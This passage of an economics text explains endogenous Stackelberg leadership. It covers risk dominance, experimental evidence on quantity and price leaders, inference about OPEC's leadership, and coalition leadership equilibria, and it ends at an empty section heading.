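Sellers with different costs face different risks when they commit. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) uses this difference to select a leader in the commitment game. It applies risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988 for players who do not know which of two equilibria to expect. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one the players reach when they start from this uncertainty and adjust their plans until no player wants to change plans.

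In a game with two players, two actions each and two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses. A player's deviation loss is the amount that player would lose by being the only one to abandon the equilibrium.

Take the quantity market again, with A producing at no cost and B paying 3 per unit. A's best output as leader is 7.5 and B's is 3. If each seller can only commit to this output or wait, the profits are:

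| | B commits to 3 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 7.5** | 11.25, −4.50 | 28.13, 0.56 |
| **A waits** | 20.25, 4.50 | 25, 4 |

If A leads, A would lose 3.13 by waiting and B would lose 5.06 by committing, and the product of these losses is 15.8. If B leads, A would lose 9 by committing and B would lose 0.50 by waiting, and the product is 4.5. The product is larger when A leads, so A, the low-cost seller, is the risk-dominant leader.

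The same payoffs determine how sure each seller must be that the other will wait before it commits. A gains 3.13 by committing if B waits and loses 9 if B also commits, so A should commit if it is at least 74 per cent sure that B will wait. B can gain only 0.50 and could lose 5.06, so it needs to be 91 per cent sure that A will wait. With equal costs, both would need to be 82 per cent sure, and the calculation would not single out a leader.

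But a cautious seller can also commit to less than its full leader output, which the small table does not allow. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore apply Harsanyi and Selten's complete procedure to the game with all possible outputs. Each seller has a belief about how likely the other is to commit. Its rival cannot observe this belief and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the example, A prefers to commit if it thinks the chance that B will commit is below 53 per cent, so B starts out thinking that A will commit with a probability of 53 per cent. B prefers to commit only if it thinks the chance that A will commit is below 11 per cent, so A starts out thinking that B will commit with a probability of 11 per cent. Given these beliefs, A's best choice is to commit and B's is to wait, which is already the equilibrium with A as leader.

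If the cost difference is smaller, both sellers may initially want to commit. They then gradually give more weight to each other's actual plans and less to their initial beliefs. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the high-cost seller is the first to switch to waiting, so the low-cost seller leads. This benefits buyers, since the price in the example is 3.75 if A leads and 4.50 if B does.

The result depends on how many chances the sellers have to commit. If there are two, A can safely pass up the first because it expects to become the leader at the second. B, the high-cost seller, knows this, so it commits to 3 units at the first chance and leads. With three chances, A leads again. Van Damme and Hurkens take this as a sign that the model with several separate periods describes commitment poorly. This dependence on the number of chances is also a reason not to rely on their result in a market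 where firms can commit at any time.

Firm size can also determine who leads when demand is uncertain. If sellers learn the strength of demand only in the second period, a seller that waits can adjust its output to it. In the quantity example with equal costs, if the rival waits, committing is less profitable than waiting once the standard deviation of the highest price any buyer would pay exceeds about 4.2. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a 1996 model of this type by Sadanand and Sadanand with one large firm and many small ones. Each small firm has too little influence on the market to gain by committing, so the large firm leads and the small firms wait to see demand before choosing their output.

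### Price leaders who would rather follow

Van Damme and Hurkens find that the low-cost firm also leads in price competition, even if both firms would rather follow. In the earlier price market, suppose A has no production costs and B pays 1 per unit.

| | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous play** | 34.17 | 24.97 |
| **A leads** | 34.32 | 26.02 |
| **B leads** | 35.22 | 25.08 |

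A gains 0.90 by following instead of leading, and B gains 0.94. B, the high-cost seller, therefore has slightly more reason to hold out for the follower's role, and it is the follower in the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the cost difference is small enough, B even earns more than A.

The calculation with two actions gives the wrong leader. If each seller can only commit to its leader price or wait, the product of the losses is larger when B leads (0.0120) than when A leads (0.0097), so B appears to be the risk-dominant leader. In the full game, a seller that doubts whether its rival will commit can choose a price between its leader and follower prices. This option makes committing less risky, and with it A is the first to give up waiting.

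The prediction for prices does not depend on the number of periods. With more chances to commit, both sellers wait until shortly before the market opens, and the low-cost seller then announces its price slightly before the other. Still, profit differences of a few hundredths seem a weak basis for predicting how real firms will behave. The result gives a reason efficient firms might often be price leaders, but habit or a difference in size could easily outweigh it.

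### When the players agree on the order

Choosing a leader is hardest when the players are identical because, as von Stengel noted, they typically want the same role. Differences between them can remove this conflict. In the price market where B pays 8 per unit, both players want A to lead: A would rather lead than follow, while B earns 0.14 by leading and 0.26 by following.

The players can also agree on who leads in games with non-monotonic best replies, where, as one player does more, the other first wants to do more and then less. In a contest, for example, A and B compete for a prize worth 36 to A and 18 to B. Each spends money to win, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If they choose simultaneously, A spends 8 and B spends 4. From there, extra spending by B would make A spend more, but extra spending by A would make B spend less.

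In the announcement game, the expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B announces early | B announces late |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces early** | 16, 2 | 18, 0 |
| **A announces late** | 20.25, 2.25 | 16, 2 |

B, the weaker player, announces "early" whatever A does, and A then prefers "late". B leads by spending only 2.25, and A responds by cutting its spending to 6.75. Both do better than under simultaneous play because they spend less on the contest. If A led, it would spend 18 and B would give up, but A prefers to follow.

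The same numbers apply to a market in which buyers spend 36 in total whatever the price, and unit costs are 1 for A and 2 for B. A's profits equal its payoffs in the table, and B's are twice its payoffs. The high-cost seller therefore leads, and the price rises from 3 to 4. So the rule that the low-cost firm leads in quantity competition depends on the shape of demand as well as on costs.

Hoffmann and Rota-Graziosi (2020), in *Endogenous timing in the presence of non-monotonicities*, extend their classification to games in which a player's payoff may rise and then fall as the other's action increases. They identify when the chance to commit benefits the players as a group, and when they still move simultaneously despite having that chance. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2025), in *The Role of Technology in an Endogenous Timing Game*, study quantity competition between firms with social concerns,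 and find that whether the firms move simultaneously or in sequence depends on the technology they adopt.

### Is the fight for the lead over?

Stackelberg held that roles are stable only if they match what both players want. They do in the contest and in the price market with a large cost difference, so neither player has a reason to challenge the order. In the ordinary quantity duopoly, both sellers want to lead, so the roles are not stable by his criterion.

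Stackelberg wrote that theory could not determine in general which duopolist would win, but van Damme and Hurkens point out that he named a likely winner in one numerical example. The price is 10 minus one hundredth of total output. An older firm has a unit cost of 2 and fixed costs of 500, and a more modern firm has a unit cost of 1.50 and fixed costs of 600. If both produce their leader outputs, the older firm loses 593.75 and the modern one 487.50. Stackelberg expected the modern firm to win because it loses less.

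By this argument, the older firm would win if the modern firm's fixed costs were above 706.25. But the firms pay their fixed costs whether they fight or follow, so these costs should matter only if a firm is about to run out of money. Compared with following, a period of fighting costs the older firm 400 and the modern firm 451.56, while a period of leading earns them an extra 396.88 and 448.44 respectively. Each firm would need slightly more than one period of leading to make up for one period of fighting, so neither has a clear advantage in a long struggle.

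Stackelberg's claim was about sellers who could try again, but the timing games avoid such a struggle rather than resolve it. In the announcement game, both sellers refuse to follow and settle for simultaneous play. In the commitment game, each seller acts only once, so a follower can't challenge the leader afterwards. Risk dominance then selects a leader if costs differ and both sellers know them.

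Competition for the lead can be expensive even in games where each seller acts only once. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a 1990 model by Arthur Robson in which committing earlier costs a firm more. If both firms want to lead, the one that gains more by leading instead of following becomes the leader. It commits at about the time when the cost equals its rival's gain from leading.

In the quantity market where B pays 3 per unit, leading instead of following is worth 7.88 to A and 3.94 to B. A therefore leads, but it pays about 3.94 to commit early enough to forestall B, which leaves it with 24.19, less than the 25 it would earn under simultaneous play. If the sellers' costs are nearly equal, the leader pays about 9 of its 18 to commit early and ends up no better off than the follower. Robson's model has a stable outcome, but rivalry for the lead is still a serious problem for the sellers,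 as Stackelberg thought.

Caruana and Einav (2005), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, come closer to Stackelberg's picture by letting players change their minds as often as they like, at a cost each time. They prove that such a game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium if there are two players with two actions each. The outcome can therefore be predictable even when players repeatedly try to gain an advantage, provided backing down is costly and the players know when the game will end.

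## What experiments and market data show

In laboratory experiments, leaders who set quantities rarely gain as much as backward induction predicts, and many earn less than they would under simultaneous play. Leaders do better when followers have less reason to resent them or would have to give up more profit to punish them. The evidence comes mainly from students who act as firms and are paid cash in proportion to their profits.

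### Followers who refuse to cut back

Most of the quantity experiments use the same market, in which the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6. This is the duopoly from the earlier sections with every output doubled and every profit multiplied by four. If the sellers move simultaneously, each should produce 8 and earn 64. If one moves first, it should produce 12 and earn 72, while its follower should produce 6 and earn 36.

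Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann assigned the roles themselves in *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (2001). Their 134 students played ten rounds, choosing whole-number outputs from 3 to 15. Some students met a randomly drawn opponent each round and others kept the same one. In a companion paper, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, give the average outputs for random matching, from which the profits in the last column follow:

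| | Predicted output | Average output | Predicted profit | Profit at the average outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous seller** | 8 | 8.07 | 64 | 63.4 |
| **Leader** | 12 | 10.19 | 72 | 55.9 |
| **Follower** | 6 | 8.32 | 36 | 45.7 |

Results in the simultaneous market matched the prediction almost exactly. In the sequential market, leaders produced less than predicted and followers produced more. At these average outputs, a leader earned about 7 less than a seller in the simultaneous market. Buyers did better in the sequential market because total output was 18.5, compared with 16.1 in the simultaneous market. When the same sellers stayed paired, they competed less fiercely, but total output was still higher in the sequential market.

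Followers chose their best reply when the leader produced 7 units or less. When the leader produced more, they exceeded their best reply by over one unit on average. This punishes the leader at little cost to the follower. If the leader produces 12 units, a follower that produces 7 instead of 6 reduces its own profit from 36 to 35 and the leader's from 72 to 60.

Dislike of unequal payoffs could explain this behaviour. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player who is behind subtracts from their own payoff a fraction α of the gap between the two payoffs. If the leader produces x, such a follower's best output in this market is

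12 − x/2 + αx/(2(1 + α)),

unless that is more than x, in which case the follower just matches the leader. With α at 0.2, the follower answers 12 with 7, and with α at 0.5 it answers with 8.

Even a slight dislike of this kind cancels the leader's gain. Once α exceeds one seventh, no output above 8 earns the leader more than 64, so a leader that knows its follower's α does best by producing 8. The average outputs in the experiment correspond to an α of about 0.4, far above one seventh, although that figure combines followers who punished and followers who did not.

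### Few players take the lead when they may choose

Huck and colleagues used the same market and random matching to test the commitment game, in which theory favours one seller leading and the other following. Thirty students played 30 rounds, choosing outputs from 3 to 15, and another 40 played ten rounds, choosing only from 6, 8 and 12.

When sellers could choose from many outputs, 24 of 445 markets ended in the predicted combination of 12 and 6 or a close equivalent, in which the leader committed to 10 and the follower chose the best reply. Both sellers produced 8 in 64 markets. When sellers had only three outputs to choose from, one led and the other chose the best reply in 10 of 200 markets, while both produced 8 in 90. The simpler game cleared up most of the students' confusion, so confusion does not explain why so few of them led.

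Students could see what large commitments earned. In the 30-round sessions, committing to an output of 12 earned 32.5 on average and committing to 8 earned 59.4, compared with 53.5 for waiting. One student who almost always committed chose 12 in half of the rounds, then switched to producing 8 in each of the last ten.

A seller that commits to 12 faces two dangers: the rival may have committed too, or it may have waited and then punish. The sessions with three outputs make it possible to separate them, because Huck and colleagues list every combination that occurred. Students committed to 12 on 38 occasions:

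| What the other seller did | Cases | Committed seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to 6** | 2 | 72 |
| **Committed to 8** | 9 | 48 |
| **Committed to 12** | 0 | 0 |
| **Waited, then produced 6** | 10 | 72 |
| **Waited, then produced 8** | 14 | 48 |
| **Waited, then produced 12** | 3 | 0 |

The average was 51.8, about the same whether the rival had committed or waited. If all 27 followers had produced 6, the average would have been 66.3, more than any other first-period choice earned. The gain therefore disappeared in these sessions because followers punished leaders; collisions alone would not have eliminated it. Fear of a collision may still have discouraged students from trying. In the longer sessions, collisions also reduced earnings. Both sellers committed to large outputs in 21 markets, and in another 27 one committed to a large output and the other to 8.

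Three of the 27 followers produced 12, which left both sellers with no profit. More often, followers punished the leader by producing 8, which reduced their own profit by only 4.

### Experience made followers tougher

One might expect followers to stop punishing once they notice that it costs them money. In the 30-round sessions the opposite happened. Huck and colleagues fitted a straight line to the followers' replies in each half. For each unit the leader added, the students cut back by 0.15 in the first half, instead of the predicted 0.5, and in the second half they *raised* their output by 0.44. These lines imply the following profits for a leader:

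| Leader's output | If followers choose best replies | First 15 rounds | Last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 55.8 | 64.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 58.9 | 49.9 |
| 12 | 72 | 50.3 | 25.3 |

By the second half, a leader did best by producing less than under simultaneous play, because followers rewarded leaders who produced little and punished those who produced a lot. Leaders responded, and the share of first-period commitments at 6 or 7 rose from 10 to 24 per cent. Opponents changed at random, so when a student punished a leader, it was mostly other students who benefited from any change in that leader's behaviour. In one of the three sessions, however, followers began close to the best reply and became only somewhat tougher, and leaders grew more aggressive.

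In a bargaining experiment, Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, let one player commit to not seeing what the other would demand. Subjects learned to use this move, but it took them a long time. Short experiments may therefore understate how often people commit, although more rounds did not help leaders in the quantity market.

### Unequal costs and announced timing

Two identical sellers have no obvious way to decide who leads, and whichever one follows has a clear grievance. In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) reduced both problems by giving one seller a unit cost of 6 and the other 8. Risk dominance then selects the low-cost seller as leader, producing 13 units to the follower's 5. Under simultaneous play, the low-cost seller produces 9 and the other 7. In Hildenbrand's survey, the low-cost seller's profit is 84.5 if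 it leads and 75.1 if neither does, ignoring the restriction to whole numbers.

Sixty students played 20 rounds with random matching, half of them in a control treatment with simultaneous play. In the 300 markets with a choice of timing, the low-cost seller led in 94, the high-cost seller led in 53, both committed in 107, and both waited in 46. Low-cost sellers that committed produced 8.99 on average, almost exactly the simultaneous output, and chose 13 in only 16 of 201 cases.

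High-cost followers stayed close to their best replies when the leader produced 11 or less, which suggests that people resent a disadvantage less when it comes from the rules than when it comes from the other player. In the seven cases where a low-cost leader produced 13 and had a follower, the follower produced 7.6 on average instead of the best reply of 5. Leaders who produced 13 earned about 45, compared with 72 from producing 9 and 74 from producing 10. Leading cautiously was therefore sensible, although the evidence on replies to large outputs comes from very few cases.

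Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the students also had little reason to wait. When both sellers had committed, a seller could have earned 12.5 per cent more, or 35 pence in actual payments, by waiting and choosing its best reply. Hildenbrand considers such weak incentives a flaw in most of these experiments and does not call the theory falsified. He compares the experiments with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma in which claims range from 180 to 300. About 80 per cent of subjects made the equilibrium claim of 180 when the penalty for the higher claim was 180, but about 80 per cent claimed 300 when the penalty was 5.

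Weak incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because payoffs are just as flat in simultaneous quantity markets, where students settle near the equilibrium. Flat payoffs reduce the profit lost to a mistake but don't push mistakes in any particular direction. They matter more for followers, because they reduce the profit a follower gives up to punish the leader.

The announcement game should be easier, because its only equilibrium treats both sellers alike: each announces "early" and produces 8. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca and colleagues had 50 students play it for 30 rounds against random opponents and another 20 play in fixed pairs, using the market with equal costs. Average profits in the last ten rounds were:

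| | Predicted | Random opponents | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both early** | 64 | 56.2 | 41.0 |
| **Leader** | 72 | 48.7 | 64.5 |
| **Follower** | 36 | 46.3 | 58.4 |
| **Both late** | 64 | 55.9 | 61.9 |

Against random opponents, sellers earned less by leading than by moving simultaneously in either period, so a seller did better to announce late if the other seller was going to. This turns a game in which announcing early is always best into one in which the players want to choose the same period. The share of early announcements rose from 57 per cent to 72 per cent and then levelled off.

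Timing choices were similar in the commitment game, where 56 to 65 per cent of students moved early, even though the theoretical predictions for the two games are opposite. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which players work out the value of moving in each period. Fonseca and colleagues mention evidence that people like to put off decisions even when they gain nothing by waiting, a preference that dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain.

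In the fixed pairs, sellers who moved in sequence did better than those who both moved early. The leader produced 8.5 on average and the follower 7.7, so moving first served more to show restraint that the follower could return than to exploit the follower. Keeping pairs together did not help in an experiment by Müller (2006), described by Hildenbrand, in which sellers could add to their first-period output in the second period. Only eight of 250 results came within 10 per cent of a leader-follower outcome.

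### Price leaders meet less resistance

A price leader leaves its follower better off than under simultaneous play, so the follower has no reason to punish the leader. Kübler and Müller (2001), in *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, tested whether the theory therefore predicts behavior more accurately. According to Hildenbrand, 120 students played 15 rounds in the published version. In their payoff table, simultaneous sellers should each charge 4 and earn 53. With sequential play, the leader should charge 6 and earn 58, and the follower should charge 5 and earn 68.

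With random matching, the median prices in the last five rounds equalled these predictions in both markets. The average prices fit less well, because leaders charged more than simultaneous sellers, as predicted, but followers did not. Moving in sequence raised followers' profits but not leaders'. The leader's predicted gain was only 5, so a follower's price slightly below the prediction could eliminate it. The experiment therefore supports the predicted ranking of leader and follower profits, but not the claim that leading is more profitable than simultaneous play.

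*Sequential Price Setting* (Heggedal, Helland and Moen, 2023) is a more recent test in a market where the predicted effect is large. It uses Hal Varian's 1980 model, in which some buyers compare prices and others are loyal to one seller. For example, two sellers might each have 30 loyal customers, with another 40 people buying from the cheaper seller and nobody willing to pay more than 10. If the sellers set prices simultaneously, they randomize their prices and each earns 300 on average. If one moves first and expects to be undercut, it can charge its loyal customers 10, which also earns 300. The follower charges slightly less than 10, sells to 70 people and earns almost 700.

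The leader could instead charge just under 4.29, a price at which the follower would rather sell only to its loyal customers than undercut. This would also earn the leader about 300. Sequential pricing can therefore raise prices to the monopoly level or leave them much lower, and in this example the leader gains from neither outcome. Heggedal and colleagues report that their laboratory data strongly support the model's qualitative predictions, including the rise towards the monopoly price. But a sizeable minority of players set low prices, in line with the model's asymmetric equilibrium.

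Price leadership should also emerge more easily when the sellers choose their own timing, because both prefer it to simultaneous play. *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports a test of the commitment game with unit costs of 2 and 8, in which the low-cost seller should lead. The experiment had 144 participants and 30 rounds, and half of the participants were in a control treatment where they could not choose their timing.

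| | Random opponents | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-cost seller leads** | 23% | 44% |
| **High-cost seller leads** | 10% | 5% |
| **Both commit early** | 6% | 8% |
| **Both wait** | 61% | 43% |

The seller that risk dominance predicts will lead did so more often than the other seller, which is the best support for risk dominance in these experiments. Fixed pairs were better at settling who should go first, although there were only six of them. Still, both sellers often waited. Given the experiment's demand and costs, the low-cost seller should earn about 182.2 by leading and 181.4 under simultaneous play. That gain is less than half a per cent, so a seller has little reason to give up the chance of seeing the other's price.

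### Noisy reports did not destroy the lead

Huck and Müller tested whether noise removes the leader's advantage, as Bagwell argued, or leaves most of it intact, as in van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The players again choose between S and C, the Stackelberg and Cournot actions. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
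| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

There were three treatments, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The follower's report of the leader's move was always right in one treatment, wrong 1 per cent of the time in another and wrong 10 per cent of the time in the last. Each leader stuck their decision inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined what the experimenters wrote on the outside. The number of leaders who chose S was:

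| Chance of a wrong report | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| **1%** | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| **10%** | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With 10 per cent noise, first-round choices suggested that Bagwell might be right, but leaders then chose S steadily more often. In an extra ten-round session with 11 leaders at this noise level, three chose S in the first round and nine chose it in each of the last three rounds. Leaders stuck to S least consistently when there was no noise, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom with such a simple game.

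Followers mostly acted as if the report were accurate. After a report of S they played C in 7.5 per cent of cases, whereas Bagwell's equilibrium requires C every time. After a report of C they played S in about 14 per cent of cases. The mixed equilibrium requires them to do so in 49 per cent of cases with the smaller noise and 38 per cent with the larger, so the leaders' choices fit that equilibrium better than the followers' do.

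In the 1 per cent treatment, leaders actually chose C in 17 cases out of 100, and chance produced only one false report. A follower who allows for leaders like these should therefore trust the report, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer would expect. Given how followers responded, a leader could expect about 4.47 marks from S and 3.93 from C.

Followers punished leaders much less here than in the quantity market, probably because of the payoffs. A follower who answers S with C gives up 1.60 of its 2.40 marks to reduce the leader's payoff by 3.20. In the quantity market, a follower could reduce the leader's payoff by 12 by giving up 1. The game also has no outcome with equal payoffs that a follower could try to enforce. Hildenbrand reports that when Werner Güth, Wieland Müller and Yossi Spiegel (2006) gave both players 20 outputs to choose from and kept the noise, the results resembled those of the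 ordinary quantity experiments. Huck and Müller's result is therefore strong evidence that noise need not ruin commitment, but much weaker evidence that leaders get their full gain in markets with more choices.

### What oil prices can and cannot reveal

Experimenters know the costs, the demand and the order of moves, but economists who study real markets usually have to infer these from prices and outputs. The standard candidate for a market leader is OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, with the many producers outside it as followers. In the dominant-producer model, each outsider is too small to affect the price, so it produces until the cost of another barrel equals the price. The dominant producer takes the outsiders' supply response into account when it chooses its own output.

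Economists can fit this model to oil data to estimate whether OPEC has market power, meaning that it holds the price above its costs. But the model assumes that OPEC anticipates the outsiders' supply, so a good fit does not by itself show that OPEC leads.

Market power and leadership can even have opposite effects on price. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, the dominant producer has no costs, and the outsiders' combined output equals the price. If the dominant producer takes the outsiders' output as given, it produces 4 and the price is 4. If it leads, it produces 6, the outsiders cut their output from 4 to 3, and the price falls to 3. A large gap between price and cost is therefore evidence of market power but not of leadership.

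The two kinds of conduct can also produce identical data. Suppose the price is 17 minus total output and the outsiders supply the price minus 5. An economist observes a price of 8, with 6 units from the large producer and 3 from the outsiders. The large producer could be a leader with a unit cost of 5, or it could have a unit cost of 2 and not lead. The economist can't tell which without knowing its costs.

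A change in demand can distinguish a market with a leader from one without. If buyers become willing to pay 3 more for every unit, the leader expands by 1.5 and the outsiders by 0.75, whereas without leadership each side expands by 1. The test works only if costs stay the same and neither side reaches a capacity limit, and in the oil market, wars, quotas and new fields often shift supply at the same time as demand. Even a clear result would show only that the large producer anticipates the others' response, not whether it had committed to its output or could still have changed it after they responded.

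## Treating a coalition as the leader

OPEC is a group of governments, each with its own oil and budget, but the dominant-producer model treats it as a single player. This is an example of partial cooperation, in which some players, the cooperators, choose their actions jointly to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider chooses for itself. Countries that sign a pollution treaty and firms that share research are in a similar position.

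If the coalition commits first, backward induction takes three steps.

1. Fix the coalition, so that everyone knows who cooperates and who does not.
2. For each joint action the coalition could take, find the Nash equilibrium of the game that the outsiders then play among themselves.
3. Add up the cooperators' payoffs in each case and choose the joint action with the highest sum.

With a single outsider, the second step is just the follower's best reply.

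### Two equilibria for a coalition

Mallozzi and Tijs, in *Conflict & Cooperation under Stackelberg Assumption*, define one equilibrium for a coalition that moves at the same time as the outsiders and another for a coalition that moves before them. Let y be the coalition's joint action, z the list of the outsiders' actions, and F(y, z) the sum of the coalition members' payoffs.

A *partial cooperative equilibrium* is a joint action y* and a list z* that meet two conditions:

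- F(y*, z*) ≥ F(y, z*) for every joint action y, so the coalition cannot raise its total by changing only its own joint action.
- No outsider can raise its payoff by changing only its own action.

This is a Nash equilibrium in which the coalition counts as one player.

Suppose for now that the outsiders have exactly one Nash equilibrium, z(y), for each joint action y the coalition can commit to. In the *leadership equilibrium*, the coalition chooses the y that maximises F(y, z(y)), and the outsiders respond with z(y).

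A coalition that moves simultaneously compares its joint actions y while holding the other players' actions z fixed at z*. A leading coalition takes into account that z changes with y. The first is Stackelberg's dependent position and the second is his independent position, with a coalition in place of one of the sellers.

Real agreements rarely cover everything their members do. *Partial cooperation in strategic multi-sided decision situations* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Lazarova, 2018) therefore lets each cooperator keep some private actions. A treaty might fix its members' emissions, for example, but leave each government free to decide how its workforce divides between clean and dirty industries. If the coalition leads, its members choose their private actions in the second stage, at the same time as the outsiders, so they are followers in those choices.

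Chakrabarti and colleagues also allow the coalition to maximise something other than the sum of its members' payoffs, such as the payoff of its worst-off member. The sum is the natural choice if members can compensate one another, and *Partial Cooperative Equilibria* (Béal, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) adopts it for that reason.

Maximising a coalition's total payoff can change behaviour even if nobody leads. Béal and colleagues study players who form a network. Each player earns 1 for every other player they can reach, directly or through others, and loses a fixed amount, say 2.5, for each of their own links. Nobody acting alone would keep a link to a player who has no other links, since they would gain 1 and lose 2.5. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore an empty network. But if five of nine players cooperate, such a link can bring each of the five an extra 1, for a total of 5, while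 only one of them loses 2.5. A partial cooperative equilibrium then exists in which all nine are connected.

### Eight users of a shared resource

Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2022), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, apply the leadership equilibrium to a resource of size 1, such as a pasture or a fishery. If all users together take X, a user who takes x gets a payoff of x(1 − X), which is the user's take multiplied by what is left. Suppose there are eight users.

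Without a coalition, each user's best reply is to take half of what the others leave, so the amount left over equals that user's own take. This is true of all eight users, so each takes 1/9 of the resource and 1/9 is left. Each user's payoff is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81.

**Five cooperate and everyone moves simultaneously.** If the coalition takes X_C in total, its summed payoff is X_C(1 − X). This has the same form as a single user's payoff, so the coalition acts like one user among four. The coalition and each of the three outsiders take 1/5, leaving 1/5. The coalition's payoff is 1/25, so each cooperator gets 1/125, while each outsider gets 1/25.

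**Five cooperate and lead.** The three outsiders see X_C and each take a quarter of the remainder, leaving the last quarter. The coalition's total payoff is therefore X_C(1 − X_C)/4, which is highest when X_C is 1/2. Each outsider then takes 1/8, and 1/8 is left. The coalition's payoff is 1/16, or 1/80 per cooperator, and each outsider gets 1/64.

| | Each cooperator takes | Each outsider takes | Left over | Cooperator's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
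|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No coalition** | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/81 | 1/81 |
| **Simultaneous play** | 1/25 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/125 | 1/25 |
| **Coalition leads** | 1/10 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/80 | 1/64 |

The table assumes that the coalition's five members share equally. Maximising their total payoff does not require this, because the total is the same however they divide the half they take. A coalition that maximised its worst-off member's payoff would also take half, but would have to divide it equally.

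Leading raises the coalition's payoff by 56 per cent over simultaneous play, compared with 12.5 per cent for the leader in the duopoly. The coalition gains more because it has three followers, which together cut back by three quarters of a unit for each unit the leader adds, while a single follower cuts back by half a unit. With k outsiders, the coalition's total payoff is 1/(k + 2)² under simultaneous play and 1/(4(k + 1)) if it leads, so leading multiplies its payoff by 9/8 with one outsider, 4/3 with two and 25/16 with three.

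When the coalition leads, the outsiders' payoff falls by 61 per cent compared with simultaneous play. Gilles and colleagues emphasise that a leading coalition of five curbs overuse. This is true compared with having no coalition, but the share of the resource left rises only from 1/9 to 1/8. The share would be 1/5 if the same coalition moved simultaneously with the outsiders, so leadership undoes most of the conservation that cooperation would otherwise bring.

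Apart from its units, this game is the same as quantity competition with a straight-line demand curve. If the price is 12 minus total output and production is free, a seller that produces 12x earns 144·x(1 − X), so each of eight independent sellers would earn 1.78. If five of them form a cartel that moves at the same time as the outsiders, each member earns 1.15 and each outsider 5.76. If the cartel moves first, each member earns 1.80 and each outsider 2.25. The price corresponds to the unused part of the resource. It is 2.40 under simultaneous play and 1.50 if the cartel leads, so the same behaviour that depletes a fishery gives buyers in a market lower prices.

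### What the agreement has to prevent

Both equilibria assume that the cooperators' agreement binds them. Under simultaneous play, a cooperator gets 0.008 by keeping to the agreement but could get 0.0144 by secretly taking 0.12 instead of 0.04, so the temptation to cheat is strong. If the coalition leads, a cooperator who cheats after the outsiders have chosen gains much less. Its best option is to take 0.1125 instead of 0.1, which raises its payoff from 0.0125 to about 0.0127.

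A leading coalition also has to bind itself as a group. Once the outsiders have settled on taking 3/8 between them, the coalition could raise its total payoff from 0.0625 to about 0.098 by cutting its own take from 1/2 to 5/16. The agreement has to rule out this large cut by the group, as well as the slight increase over the agreed amount that each member would like to make alone.

Béal and colleagues prove that the partial cooperative equilibrium is the only solution with three particular properties. One is consistency, which means that if some players carry out their equilibrium actions and leave, the rest have no reason to reconsider theirs. They looked for a similar characterisation of the leadership equilibrium but did not find one. One obstacle is that the leadership equilibrium can fail consistency. In the shared resource example, the coalition is tempted to reconsider once the outsiders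 take their 3/8 and leave.

### Why leading cannot lower the coalition's total

Mallozzi and Tijs state that a coalition's total payoff is at least as high when it leads as under simultaneous play, provided the outsiders have only one possible response to each joint action by the coalition. They give no proof but mention that Michael Finus verified the result by direct calculation for identical players with quadratic payoffs. The argument for a single leader also applies in general, with the outsiders' Nash equilibrium replacing the follower's best reply.

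If y* and z* form a partial cooperative equilibrium, z* is a Nash equilibrium among the outsiders when the coalition plays y*. If the outsiders have no other Nash equilibrium given y*, the coalition can secure F(y*, z*) by committing to y*.

The coalition could commit to taking 1/5 of the shared resource. The outsiders would again take 1/5 each, and the coalition would get 1/25, the same as under simultaneous play. It commits to taking 1/2 instead because that gives it a higher payoff, 1/16.

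The guarantee covers the coalition's total but not each member's payoff. If the members differ, some may lose when the coalition leads unless the others compensate them.

A coalition gains nothing by leading if outsiders do not respond to its choice. Chakrabarti and colleagues find this in a model of a pollution treaty, where every country has L units of labour and loses half a unit of utility for each unit of emissions worldwide. A country outside the treaty emits L − 1 regardless of what the members emit. With L equal to 9 and two countries in the treaty, each member emits 1.25 instead of 8, and the outsiders still emit 8. The members would choose the same emissions if they led. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that a treaty's success does not always depend on moving first.

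They also say that every partial cooperative equilibrium is a leadership equilibrium if each cooperator's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the coalition's joint action and another that depends only on the outsiders' actions. This is not quite enough, because the outsiders may still respond to the joint action. Suppose the coalition chooses y and gets z − y², while a single outsider chooses z and gets −(z − y)², so the outsider's best response is to copy the coalition. Under simultaneous play, the coalition takes z as given and chooses y = 0, which earns it nothing. If it leads, it gets y − y², so it chooses y = 1/2 and earns 1/4. The condition is sufficient if the outsiders' choices also do not depend on the joint action, as in the pollution model.

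### If the outsiders could respond in several ways

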